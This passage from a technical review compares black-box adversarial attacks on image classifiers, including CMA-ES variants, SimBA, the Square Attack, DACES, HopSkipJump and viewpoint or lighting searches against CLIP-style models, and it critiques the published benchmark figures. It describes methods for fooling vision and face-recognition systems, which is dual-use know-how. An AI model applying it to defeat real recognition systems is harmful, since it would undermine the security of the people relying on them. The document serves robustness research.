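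When they reran the parsimonious attack for comparison, it performed nearly as well as CMA-ES. The attack searches greedily over only the signs of blocks and does not sample from a Gaussian. In untargeted attacks with a limit of 0.05, full CMA-ES succeeded on 99.2% of images with a mean of 630 queries, and the parsimonious attack on 98.4% with 702. With a limit of 0.01, CMA-ES succeeded on 80.4% with a mean of 1,921 queries, and the parsimonious attack on 80.3% with 2,104. Both succeeded on every image in the targeted attacks, where CMA-ES needed about 7% fewer queries.

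*A cma-es-based adversarial attack on black-box deep neural networks* (2019) reports a higher success rate and 30% fewer queries than an earlier black-box attack on ImageNet. Despite the name "CMA-ES", its attack fits an independent Gaussian, so it doesn't learn correlations between variables.

### The search space and the moves

Meunier and colleagues also compared two search spaces using the same optimiser, diagonal CMA-ES. In the first, each tile could take any value within the limit. In the second, each tile was set to +0.05 or −0.05, and the optimiser searched for numbers that set the probability of each sign. With 30 tiles, untargeted attacks on InceptionV3 took a median of 189 queries in the first and 20 in the second, with success rates of 97.2% and 97.7%.

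The starting strength probably explains much of this. The continuous version starts from standard normal values passed through the tanh formula, which change each tile by about 56% of the limit on average, while the sign version uses the full limit from the first query. But in targeted attacks, the sign version's success rate was only 64.2%, compared with 94.0% for the continuous version. The differences between these two versions are much larger than those between diagonal and full CMA-ES.

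The form of the moves also matters. Roith and colleagues found that CBO succeeded on 19.6% of images when it could change many cosine waves at once, and on 59.1% when they changed its noise so that each candidate altered one wave at a time, as SimBA does. Adding random squares raised the success rate from 79.1% to 98.8%, but they also changed the search space and reduced the population from 50 to 10 in that comparison.

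SimBA's own result in the cosine basis needs more care. It succeeded on 86.9% of images and NES on 68.7%, and it needed fewer queries on average even with failed runs included (2,982 compared with 5,443). But NES had to keep the Euclidean length of its change to 3 or less, while SimBA's changes averaged 4.6. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA with an enforced limit of 5, its success rates were lower than those of NES under the tighter limit of 3:

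| Network | SimBA, length at most 5 | NES, length at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 64.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16 | 92.1% | 96.4% |

The two experiments used different images and different sets of waves, so the gaps of four or five points are not precise. NES also used far more queries, averaging 3,418 in its successful runs on InceptionV3, compared with 651 for SimBA. With SimBA's usual step size of 0.2, the maximum length reaches 5 after 625 accepted steps, or roughly 900 queries. The attack then can't progress further, even if most of its query budget is unused. A smaller step size might have let it use those queries and succeed more often.

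Roith and colleagues could not reproduce SimBA's published success rate of 97.8% and mean of 1,283 queries. They list these figures under InceptionV3 and repeated the test on that network, but *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports them for ResNet-50 and describes InceptionV3 as much harder to attack. The difference in networks probably explains much of the discrepancy.

Their CIFAR-10 comparison has a similar problem. They list SimBA's mean of 353 queries beside 314 for NES and 173 for CBO in untargeted attacks, but the original experiment appears to have been targeted, which is harder.

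The cosine-wave experiments did not include CMA-ES. None of these studies compared it with SimBA or ZOO, the coordinate-wise gradient attack, using the same images, limit and budget. Roith and colleagues list both ZOO and CMA-ES in a wider overview, where ZOO has a mean of 16,800 queries on InceptionV3. They took that figure from another paper, and some of the runs behind it must have exceeded the overview's stated budget of 10,000 queries.

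*EvoBA* (2021) tests an evolution strategy against SimBA on the same ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. The strategy changes a few pixels at a time and learns no covariance. It needed fewer queries on average than SimBA, which took 206.5 in the rerun, and it changed about 18 pixels, compared with 99 for SimBA. The comparison is uneven, however, because EvoBA was tested on 2,000 images and SimBA on only 50.

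Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe the effect of the optimiser on score-based attacks as under-explored, even though BlackboxBench had already compared many complete attacks. They also mention an earlier comparison of CMA-ES, genetic algorithms and differential evolution for changing a single pixel on CIFAR-10. A single-pixel search has five variables, two for the position and three for the colour, so CMA-ES could adapt its whole covariance within roughly a hundred queries. It is less clear whether the covariance would capture anything useful, since Roith and colleagues found only weak structure in the loss as the pixel's position changed.

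The Square Attack provides a stronger challenge to CMA-ES than SimBA does, because both have results under the same limit of 0.05 per value. In untargeted attacks, the mean number of queries was as follows:

| Network | Square Attack | Full CMA-ES, 50 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 197 | 630 |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 270 |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 219 |

All the success rates were above 99%. The Square Attack used the margin loss. When CMA-ES also used a margin loss, it needed 491 queries on InceptionV3, which reduced the difference between the methods but did not eliminate it. In targeted attacks on that network, both methods succeeded on every image, with means of 4,584 and 6,662 queries.

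The Square Attack's advantage comes mainly from moving squares freely around the image, which a fixed grid of tiles does not allow. It doesn't show that keeping one image and accepting improvements is a better search rule than CMA-ES. With scattered pixels in place of squares, the attack averaged 339 queries on ResNet-50, more than the 270 for CMA-ES over tiles. When Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave every pixel and colour an independent random sign, the mean rose to 401. With squares but without the starting stripes, the mean was only 91.

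### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by including adversarial inputs in its training data. Meunier and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way on 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of about 0.031 and a maximum of 20,000 queries. The parsimonious attack succeeded on 42.0% of images with a mean of 1,130 queries. Full CMA-ES, using 20 tiles per side, succeeded on 40.2%, or 18 fewer images, with a mean of 1,676 queries. A 20-step white-box gradient attack succeeded on 36%, although more steps or restarts might have raised that figure.

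With the same tiles, diagonal CMA-ES had a success rate of only 31.3%, the largest gap between the full and diagonal versions in the paper's untargeted experiments. Although the search had just 1,200 variables, a run that used all 20,000 queries would replace only about 0.7% of the full matrix at the default rates, so it is again hard to see how learned correlations could explain the gap. Using 10 tiles per side made a similar difference, lowering the success rate of full CMA-ES to 30.4%.

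Roith and colleagues tested CBO on a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and using up to a million queries per image. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. CBO lowered it to 88.53%, the Square Attack to 88.25%, and a standard white-box gradient attack to 89.62%. They did not run CMA-ES.

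On the same type of network, Andriushchenko and colleagues also limited the change to a Euclidean length of 2 and each attack to 10,000 queries. SimBA left robust accuracy at 87.6%, while the Square Attack lowered it to 16.7%. A white-box attack with 100 restarts lowered it only to 59.8%. SimBA and the Square Attack both make moves of a fixed form and keep those that help, yet their results on this network differ far more than any Meunier and colleagues measured between full and diagonal CMA-ES.

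## Searches that see only the predicted label

When a classifier returns only its predicted label, an evolution strategy cannot rank candidates on the same side of the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes), because they all receive the same label.

Attacks usually break the ties by ranking candidates by the length of their change, which the tester can compute without a query, plus a penalty for a correct label:

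$$F(x) = \lVert x - x_{\text{orig}} \rVert_2 + p(x), \qquad p(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the label is wrong,} \\ M & \text{if the label is correct.} \end{cases}$$

DACES, Duwe and colleagues' 2026 adaptation of CMA-ES to label-only attacks, minimises the length of the change to the image, with a very large or infinite penalty M if the image is still classified correctly. Suppose a batch contains misclassified images with changes of length 7, 9 and 12, and a correctly classified one with a change of length 5. The ranking from best to worst is 7, 9, 12, 5. The mean of the search distribution moves toward shorter changes until some candidates cross back over the decision boundary. The penalty then keeps the search near the boundary, and it can improve only by moving along the boundary to a point nearer the original image.

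This fails if the network labels every candidate correctly. With an infinite M they all tie again, and with a finite M the candidates with the smallest changes rank best, which draws the search back toward the original image. The search therefore needs at least one misclassified candidate to start.

The distance term also leaves the covariance less to adapt to. Among misclassified candidates, F is the distance to the original image, so its contours are spheres. A spherical sampling distribution already suits such a function, even when the search works over equal square tiles. The network affects the ranking only by determining which candidates get the correct label, so any benefit from stretching the distribution must come from the shape of the decision boundary.

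### How DACES works

Most label-only attacks start from a badly distorted image that the model gets wrong and work inward. DACES starts with its mean at the original image. It holds the mean there and multiplies the step size by about 1.5 every generation until some candidates are misclassified, and then begins ordinary optimisation. If the step size grew too slowly, the search would waste queries, and if it grew too fast, the first failure would lie needlessly far out. On ResNet-50, DACES always found its first failure within three generations. (The paper says that one misclassified candidate out of 23 ends this phase, but its threshold of 95% correct labels would require two.)

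DACES also saves queries by not always checking the whole batch. At first it queries only the shortest change in the batch. If that change fools the network, DACES assumes that the longer ones do too and ranks them all by length. Once the shortest change has failed, DACES queries the six shortest of the 23 changes, which carry about 88% of the weight in the update, and assumes that the rest fool the network. When three-quarters of those six are classified correctly, it queries the whole batch. It can later go back to querying six changes, but not to querying one.

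In a version with 21 candidates per generation, this query plan let a run of 30,000 queries last 2,575 generations on average instead of 1,428. Almost all of the saving came from generations in which DACES queried only the six or so shortest changes. When Duwe and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time, performance fell most without the query plan. Without the growing step size, the attack found no adversarial input for up to three of 200 images.

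The main version of DACES runs diagonal CMA-ES over a 16-by-16 grid of tiles with three colour values each, or 768 variables. Its automatic tuning chooses learning rates that replace at least 0.5% of each variance per generation. Even without the query plan, 30,000 queries would allow 1,300 generations, enough to replace more than 99% of each starting value. DACES therefore has enough time to adapt its variances, unlike the score-based attacks in which full CMA-ES barely changed its matrix. But none of the tests held the variances fixed, so they do not show whether the adaptation helped.

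The choice of search space made a large difference in the tests. On ResNet-50, the average change after 30,000 queries had a length of about 1.0 with tiles and 1.2 with smooth interpolation. The length was 12.8 when DACES could change only a regular grid of single pixels, and 28.8 when it could change only one rectangle of the image. With the rectangle, the attack also failed entirely on 12.5% of images.

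### What the geometric attacks assume

The main rivals of DACES do not adapt a distribution. They use simple geometry to find a nearer point on the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start at a point x on the boundary, take B tiny random steps from it in directions u, and query the label after each one. With φ = 1 for a wrong label and φ = −1 for a correct one, they compute

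$$g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b .$$

HopSkipJump adds the random steps that lead to a wrong label and subtracts those that lead to a correct one, so the result points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the failure region. HopSkipJump moves the image in this direction and then bisects along the line to the original image, which usually brings it back to the boundary at a point nearer the original. Labels are informative here because the random steps land on both sides of the boundary.

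The method assumes that the boundary is smooth, meaning that the gradient of the margin between the classes changes gradually and does not vanish on the boundary. The guaranteed accuracy of g worsens with the square of δ times the number of variables, so the steps must be extremely short for a whole image. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version that knows the true gradient converges to a point where the line to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. This point need not be the nearest failure, since a curved boundary can have several such points. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs, the number of samples per estimate grows with the square root of the iteration number.

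CGBA estimates the same direction but relies on it less. It draws a semicircle from the original image to the current boundary point, in the plane that contains the estimated direction, and bisects along this curve. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original as the current point. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it where a line from the original meets it at a right angle, which is the nearest failure in that plane. An error in the estimate tilts the plane, but the search still finds the nearest failure within it.

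On ResNet-50, *CGBA* reports a median perturbation length of 0.86 after 10,000 queries, compared with 2.49 for HopSkipJump. Part of that gap is probably due to the search space, because CGBA searched over low-frequency cosine waves and HopSkipJump apparently searched over all pixels. On CIFAR-10, where every method searched the full image, the medians were 0.152 for CGBA and 0.161 for HopSkipJump.

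Flatness matters more in targeted attacks, where the region with the desired label is often narrow and its boundary strongly curved, so the semicircle can lead to a poor point. A variant called CGBA-H looks for a misclassified point on the semicircle and then bisects along the straight line from that point to the original. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, its median perturbation length after 10,000 queries was 9.47, compared with 17.26 for plain CGBA and 17.68 for HopSkipJump.

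Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, need neither an estimated direction nor a point exactly on the boundary. They form a triangle from the original image, the current misclassified image and a possible next one. If β is the angle at the original image and α the angle at the next one, the law of sines gives

$$\frac{\text{new length}}{\text{old length}} = \frac{\sin(\alpha + \beta)}{\sin \alpha} .$$

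α starts at 90°, which puts the next image on the same semicircle that CGBA uses. At this α, setting β = 30° makes the change 13% shorter. The attack raises α after a success and lowers it after a failure. It tries random planes within the lowest 10% of cosine frequencies. It makes the weakest assumptions about the boundary but also gathers the least information about it. Wang and colleagues designed it for budgets of about 1,000 queries.

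### DACES against its rivals

Duwe and colleagues ran each attack for 30,000 queries on 200 images per network, and averaged DACES over ten runs. They compared the attacks by the area under the curve of median length against queries, where lower is better. Their fifth attack is a (1+1)-CMA-ES with diagonal covariance. Dong, Su and colleagues developed it to fool face-recognition systems (*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, 2019). These are the areas on ImageNet, where ViT is a transformer, a type of network that does not rely on convolutional filters, and "robust" marks adversarially trained networks.

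| Network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA-H | Triangle Attack | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 107,729 | 122,970 | 377,780 | 191,133 | 213,668 |
| ResNet-101 | 114,174 | 129,996 | 435,364 | 203,052 | 217,533 |
| VGG-16 | 90,308 | 85,002 | 78,872 | 161,763 | 161,167 |
| ViT | 214,425 | 218,035 | 103,177 | 380,992 | 379,982 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 170,432 | 244,118 | 286,838 | 305,901 | 331,156 |
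| Robust ResNet-101 | 185,084 | 363,201 | 714,723 | 334,938 | 292,567 |
| Robust VGG-16 | 142,120 | 139,026 | 128,073 | 222,726 | 190,376 |
| Average | 146,325 | 186,050 | 303,547 | 257,215 | 255,207 |

Dividing an area by 30,000 gives the average length over the whole run, which is 4.9 for DACES and 6.2 for HopSkipJump. Much of the 21% difference comes from one network, the robust ResNet-101. Without it, the average areas are about 139,900 and 156,500, a difference of 11%. DACES came first on four of the seven networks. It lost to both CGBA-H and HopSkipJump on the two VGG-16 networks, and on ViT its area was more than twice that of CGBA-H.

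The ranking also depends on the query budget. After 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack had found by far the shortest changes, with medians averaging 8.9 over the seven networks, compared with 20.1 for DACES. After 30,000 queries, Triangle Attack was last at 5.5. DACES was first at 1.58, and the older (1+1)-CMA-ES was second at 1.76 despite its large area.

According to the paper's abstract, DACES had the best average performance across networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in 100 classes. This is wrong for CIFAR-100 alone, where the average area was 32,021 for CGBA-H, 36,100 for HopSkipJump and 40,819 for DACES. On the three convolutional networks, HopSkipJump's area was less than a third of DACES's. The claim holds only if one pools all eleven networks, because the much larger ImageNet figures then dominate the average.

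The CGBA-H figures for the ResNets need more caution. *CGBA* reports a median length of 0.91 for this variant on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, but the median in the rerun was 8.84. HopSkipJump's median was 2.49 in both experiments, so a different choice of images can hardly explain the gap. Duwe and colleagues left out plain CGBA because it "failed in most cases", which also suggests a problem with how the code ran. If the published figure is right, CGBA-H gets closer to the original image in 10,000 queries than DACES does in 30,000 (a median of 0.91 against 1.25). The same is true on ResNet-101 (1.03 against 1.18).

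DACES also had the advantage of settings tuned for ImageNet by an automatic program, which minimised the area under the same curve. The other attacks kept their published settings. The tuning mattered mainly in the first 10,000 queries. DACES gave almost the same results on 800 further images, so the tuning had not simply fitted the settings to the original 200.

### Running time and a combined attack

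On ImageNet, DACES took 25.0 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 75.2 for CGBA-H, 126.0 for Triangle Attack and 300.5 for the (1+1)-CMA-ES. Using a population saves time because the processor can run a batch of candidates at once, whereas the (1+1)-CMA-ES needs each label before it can draw the next candidate. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA-H took almost the same time, at 23.6 and 23.8 seconds.

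Duwe and colleagues describe DACES as more than three times as fast as any other attack on ImageNet, but their HopSkipJump program ran only on a CPU. When they also ran DACES on a CPU, on ResNet-50, it took 4,332 seconds, compared with 4,743 for HopSkipJump. A GPU version of HopSkipJump might be much faster, since most of its queries come in batches.

They also imagined an ensemble that picks the best of all five attacks for each image. Its changes averaged 1.44 in length with DACES and 2.26 without it, so DACES finds short changes that the others miss. But the robust ResNet-101 again accounts for most of this difference, with lengths of 1.92 with DACES and 5.81 without it. On the other six networks, leaving out DACES makes the average change 23% longer. On CIFAR-100 it makes almost no difference, with averages of 0.29 and 0.30. A properly working CGBA might reduce the contribution of DACES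 further.

### Learned variances as a guide to coordinates

Dong and colleagues tested the (1+1)-CMA-ES from 2019 with and without learned variances, which provides better evidence about the effect of adaptation. The algorithm keeps one misclassified face image, adds a random change, and accepts the result if it is still misclassified and closer to the original image.

In high dimensions, a purely random step almost never brings the image closer to the original, because the step is nearly at right angles to the line between them. Dong and colleagues set the standard deviation of the step to 1% of the current distance. If the step changed all 37,632 values of a 112-by-112 face image, it would typically be almost twice as long as that distance and would leave the image about 2.2 times as far from the original. They prove that the chance of success falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is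 the number of values. Their attack therefore adds a small pull toward the original image to every step, and strengthens the pull when more than a fifth of recent steps have succeeded.

After each success, the attack updates its evolution path and the variance of each variable. It then uses the variances in an unusual combination of an evolution strategy and coordinate-wise search. Each step changes only a twentieth of the variables, and the probability of picking a variable is proportional to its learned variance. The table shows the mean squared change after 10,000 queries, in units of 0.0001, for attacks that stop three systems from recognising a face.

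| Version | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variances, all variables change | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Learned variances, all variables change | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Learned variances, variables picked with equal probability | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Learned variances, variables picked by variance | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the variances reduced the squared change by 8% to 10%, or the change itself by only 4% to 5%. Changing fewer variables at a time reduced it more, even when the attack ignored the variances in picking them. Picking them by variance then reduced the squared change by another 13% to 16%. So the variances help more in choosing which variables to change than in shaping the random steps. Picking by variance can also reinforce chance choices. A variable left out of a step adds nothing to its path, so its variance falls and the attack becomes less likely to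 pick it again.

The gains over other attacks were far larger. After 5,000 queries on SphereFace, the squared change was about 33 times smaller than that of the next best method. The complete attack also searched over a 45-by-45 pattern of changes, while the others used their default settings, so this gap is weak evidence of how much the variances helped. In a test on a commercial face-verification service with only ten pairs of photographs, the squared change was about six times smaller than that of the next best method.

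### A wide range of learning rates

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) used diagonal CMA-ES with a population two years before DACES, to search over all 150,528 values of an image. The attack draws candidates around a point on the boundary, adds the directions that lead to wrong labels and subtracts those that lead to correct ones. It then moves along the sum and bisects back toward the original image. With equal weights and equal variances, the sum would be essentially HopSkipJump's estimate. EvolBA uses distance-based weights and learned variances instead.

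On 50 images, EvolBA made smaller changes than HopSkipJump after 30,000 queries on three of four networks. On two of the three, the margin was small, such as 3.09 compared with 3.28 on VGG-19. On InceptionV3, EvolBA's changes measured 1.85 and HopSkipJump's 31.48. HopSkipJump seems to have malfunctioned there, since the Boundary Attack, an older and usually much slower random walk along the boundary, reached 2.05. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump was ahead on every network except InceptionV3.

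A preliminary experiment with ten images approximates the missing fixed-covariance test. Tajima and Ono varied the main learning rate for the variances from 0.00001 to 0.4. At the lowest rate, a whole run would replace at most about 1% of the variances, and the final change to the image had an average length of 2.39. The average length was lowest, at 2.19, with a rate of 0.1 and rose to 2.43 with a rate of 0.4. With only ten images, these differences could easily be noise. By contrast, reducing the initial step size from 1 to 0.001 cut the average length from 60.51 to 2.37.

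### Variances without correlations

DACES, EvolBA and the (1+1)-CMA-ES all ignore correlations. Their results show that a label-only evolution strategy can do well without learning correlations, but they don't show whether learning them would improve it.

If the boundary were a straight line at 45 degrees to both axes, diagonal CMA-ES would keep its cloud round, as in the rotated valley, but a cloud stretched along the boundary would probably work better. With 768 tiles, the variances would hardly reflect the boundary's direction either. If the direction across the boundary involves all tiles equally, removing all the variance in that direction lowers each tile's variance by only 1/768, or 0.13%.

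Running DACES with a full covariance matrix and everything else unchanged would test whether correlations help. A similar result would not prove them useless, though, because with Hansen's default learning rates a run of 30,000 queries would replace only about 4% of that matrix.

One label-only attack used a full covariance matrix years before Duwe and colleagues described theirs as the first with the original CMA-ES. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) presented it in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. Because CMA-ES needs only a ranking, they could replace the distance formula with people in some experiments. These people looked at the misclassified candidates and picked those most similar to the original image. In a test where 20 participants each chose five images out of as many as 20, an individual's choices differed from the group's average by 0.73 images, compared with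 1.18 for a standard distance formula.

Using a distance formula instead of people, the attack fooled a digit classifier on all 100 test images with 720 queries each. But it searched over 784 pixels for only 180 generations of four candidates. At the default learning rates, that would have replaced less than 0.1% of its covariance matrix, so learned correlations contributed practically nothing to its success.

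Salamati and colleagues also tried a much smaller search space, with three variables that darken the red, green and blue channels of the whole image. They ran three generations of 240 candidates and fooled the classifier on every traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 test image. With so few variables and such large batches, the default learning rates would replace nearly the whole covariance matrix in every generation, including the correlations. They did not try a fixed covariance, and with 720 candidates in a space of three variables, random search might have succeeded too.

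## From single failures to regions of failure

A tester who changes the scene in a picture instead of its pixels can often work with a dozen variables or fewer, such as the position of a camera or the brightness of a lamp. With so few variables, CMA-ES can learn its covariance matrix before the search ends, and the tester can describe a failure in words, such as "the camera is slightly too low".

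### What few parameters make possible

The covariance matrix for ten camera parameters has only 55 distinct entries. At Hansen's default settings, CMA-ES would draw ten candidates per generation and replace about 40% of its initial matrix in 15 generations, compared with about 0.05% in 400 generations for the 32-by-32 colour pattern.

The covariance matrix can also capture correlations between parameters and differences in their scale. Raising a camera and the point it looks at by the same amount makes the object slide down the frame, while raising only the camera shows the object from above. If sliding the object down lowers the network's confidence, the search should change the two heights together. The parameters also have different units, so a step of 1 may be tiny for an angle in degrees but large for a coordinate between −1 and 1. CMA-ES can learn suitable scales, but a tester can rescale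 the parameters beforehand without querying the network.

Two studies used such searches against vision-language models, which match images with text. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied six numbers that rotate, shift and resize an object in a photograph. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) varied 12 numbers that set the position, brightness and radius of three artificial lights. Both studies attacked OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

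| Accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Object pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.0% | 97% |
| Random settings | 62.6% | 71% |
| Settings found by CMA-ES | 18.0% | 46% |

The random settings are a weak baseline. Ruan and colleagues averaged ten random poses per photograph, whereas their search could concentrate on the worst poses it found. The lighting search had 4,000 tries per photograph (200 generations of 20 candidates), and its random baseline involved no optimisation. Random search with the same number of tries might have closed much of the gap. Some of the drop may also come from the programs that redraw the photographs, since even random settings produced a drop of 26 to 35 points.

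The latent code that an image generator takes as input is a less certain case. Searching over latent codes keeps the pictures realistic, but each code often contains hundreds of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes evolutionary searches over such codes for varied images that fool a classifier.

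### CMA-Search

Madan and colleagues developed CMA-Search, the best-known search of this kind. To control exactly what their networks were trained on, they rendered about 0.5 million training images from 3D models of everyday objects, with 40 models in each of 11 categories. Every object had the same plain material and background. They sampled the camera and lighting settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so any new image within those ranges came from the same distribution as the training data.

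Ten numbers describe the camera: three each for its position, the point it looks at and its upward direction, and one for its field of view. Each of the one to four lights adds another 11 numbers.

CMA-Search starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and places the mean of its Gaussian at that image's camera settings. It draws new settings, renders an image for each and runs the network on the images. If the network misclassifies any of them, the search stops. Otherwise it ranks the settings by the probability of the correct class, lowest first, and updates the mean and covariance. It stops after 15 generations even if it has found no error. A second version changes the lights and keeps the camera fixed.

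The table also gives each network's accuracy on ordinary random views of the same objects. The size of a change is the distance between the old and new settings as a percentage of the permitted range.

| Network | Accuracy on random views | Camera search succeeds | Mean camera change | Light search succeeds | Mean light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
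| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT, a transformer trained on less data | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Two of the convolutional networks have designs that should make them insensitive to small shifts of the object in the frame. The camera search succeeded less often on them than on the plain ResNet-18, but it still succeeded on about half of their images. Each rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting images, so a rate of 71% has a margin of error of about six points.

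The success rates closely follow the networks' ordinary error rates. The three transformers make the most mistakes on random views and were the easiest to fool, while the anti-aliased network makes the fewest and was the hardest. A network with 75% accuracy would misclassify at least one of ten independent random views 94% of the time, and CMA-Search may render about 150 views. Views near a correctly classified one are not independent and are probably easier to classify than average, but some of the successes may still have required little searching.

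Madan and colleagues do not report a random search, a coordinate-wise search or a version with a fixed covariance in their results or methods. They mention that gradient descent struggled with so few parameters, but give no figures. With ten parameters, a coordinate-wise search could try a step in each direction along every axis in 20 renders, so this comparison would have needed little compute.

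The mean changes may overstate the distance to the nearest failure, which may be even less than 1.83%. CMA-Search returns the first failure it draws, which need not be the nearest, and the initial spread of the Gaussian largely determines how far away the first candidates lie.

Madan and colleagues also tested photographs from ImageNet, using a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. They found failures of a ResNet-18 and of CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, but gave only examples. They left out blurry results and could not be sure that the new views resembled the training data.

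### The argument about class boundaries

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations for why a network fails on inputs so close to an image it classifies correctly. The network may have learned an irregular function, with wrong answers scattered among right ones, which training it to be smoother would fix. Or the function may be smooth but put the boundary between classes slightly in the wrong place. Some theories hold that nearly all high-dimensional inputs lie close to a true class boundary. If so, a slightly misplaced boundary would cause failures near almost every correctly classified input.

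They first tested networks on artificial points. Every coordinate lies between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so a threshold on any single coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but CMA-Search found a failure within the training range from nearly every starting point, unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the number of training points needed for robustness by almost 100, and at 500 dimensions, ten million points were not enough.

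With 20 dimensions, only about one in a million points of the first class (1 in 2²⁰) lies in the corner where all the coordinates are positive. A training set of 100,000 points probably has none there. The network can be wrong throughout much of that corner with almost no effect on its accuracy, but a search that follows falling confidence can still reach it.

Madan and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the space to see the shape of the failures. One axis ran from the starting point to the failure, and the other ran in a random direction perpendicular to it. In these slices, the failures form a contiguous strip beside the true boundary, which is good evidence that the network's boundary is misplaced, at least on this data.

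They also retrained a network that had become robust, changing one thing at a time. CMA-Search succeeded from 8% of starting points when they drew new training data, and from 99% when they kept the original data but used a different random initialisation. The true boundary was the same in both cases, so its complexity alone cannot explain which networks fail.

The evidence from rendered images is weaker. Madan and colleagues could not draw similar slices because the exact boundaries between object categories in image space are unknown. They plotted the camera settings of the misclassified images and found that errors did not cluster in any part of camera space, including at unusual viewpoints or with upside-down objects, which both give people trouble.

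They take the image results as support for the boundary explanation, but a ragged function would also produce scattered errors. The plots don't show which explanation is right, because they show at most three parameters at a time and combine images of different objects. Each object could have its own compact failure regions that disappear in the combined plot. A chair also remains a chair from every camera position, so the camera space of a single object contains no true class boundary. The boundary explanation therefore requires that a small camera movement produce an image close to images of another class, and nobody has measured whether it does.

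The boundary explanation would lose support if smoother training removed most of the failures without additional data, or if dense sampling around a failure found isolated mistakes surrounded by correct answers.

### From a point to a map

CMA-Search returns one failing point and does not explore the region around it. A full map would show the network's behaviour throughout the permitted range. Testing ten values of each camera parameter would take 100 images for two parameters and ten billion for ten.

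A map of failure regions takes less computation to build if it uses estimates instead of exact answers. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) estimates a classifier's accuracy at different places in a generator's latent space and looks for directions in which the accuracy falls. It demonstrates the method on corrupted images of handwritten digits, which are far simpler than photographs.

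The final Gaussian of a CMA-ES run can be a poor description of a failure region. When Ruan and colleagues drew poses from their learned Gaussian, OpenCLIP classified 54.0% of the images correctly, only about nine points fewer than with random poses. At the centre of the Gaussian, it classified 18.0% correctly. For five images, they also found that the attack succeeded less often as they widened the Gaussian. The centre was therefore worse for the model than its surroundings, although there could be equally bad poses elsewhere.

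A physical test gives better evidence that some of these failures extend over a range of poses. Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects, reproducing the harmful poses by hand and therefore only approximately. OpenCLIP classified 51.3% of the 3,807 frames correctly, compared with 100% of the natural views and none of the computed images.

### One Gaussian, several regions

Suppose a network fails when the camera is 60 degrees to the left or right of an object, but not when it is in front. The search starts at the front. If half of the selected candidates come from each side, the covariance stretches sideways but the mean stays at the front, where the network is correct. Sooner or later, a batch has three selected candidates from the right and one from the left, and with equal weights the mean moves 30 degrees to the right. It is now 30 degrees from the right region and 90 from the left,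 so most of the next selected candidates also come from the right. As the step size shrinks, the search stops sampling the left region.

This is the correct behaviour for an algorithm that looks for one minimum. To find several regions, the tester can fit several Gaussians at once. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) does this for camera positions with GMVFool, a method that fits a mixture of five Gaussians. GMVFool found more varied harmful viewpoints than ViewFool, an earlier method with a single distribution. ViewFool included a term that rewards spread, but according to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) it still could not find diverse viewpoints.

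Restarting CMA-ES from random points is simpler, but no information passes between runs. If there are five failure regions and each run is equally likely to end in any of them, finding all five takes 11.4 runs on average. With ten regions it takes 29.3. Real regions differ in size, and runs may almost never end in a small one.

### Archives of varied failures

An archive prevents some of this repetition by recording what the search has already found. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, in which the user picks a few features in which solutions should differ. For a classifier, these might be camera height and brightness. The program divides the possible combinations into a grid and keeps the best solution found so far, called an elite, in each cell. It repeatedly picks a random elite, changes it slightly and works out which cell the new solution belongs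 to. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or the new solution scores higher than the current elite.

If the score is the margin loss, every cell with a positive value contains a failure, but a cell with a negative value may still contain one that the search has not found. Failures in two adjacent cells may not belong to one connected region, because the images can differ greatly in parameters that the grid leaves out.

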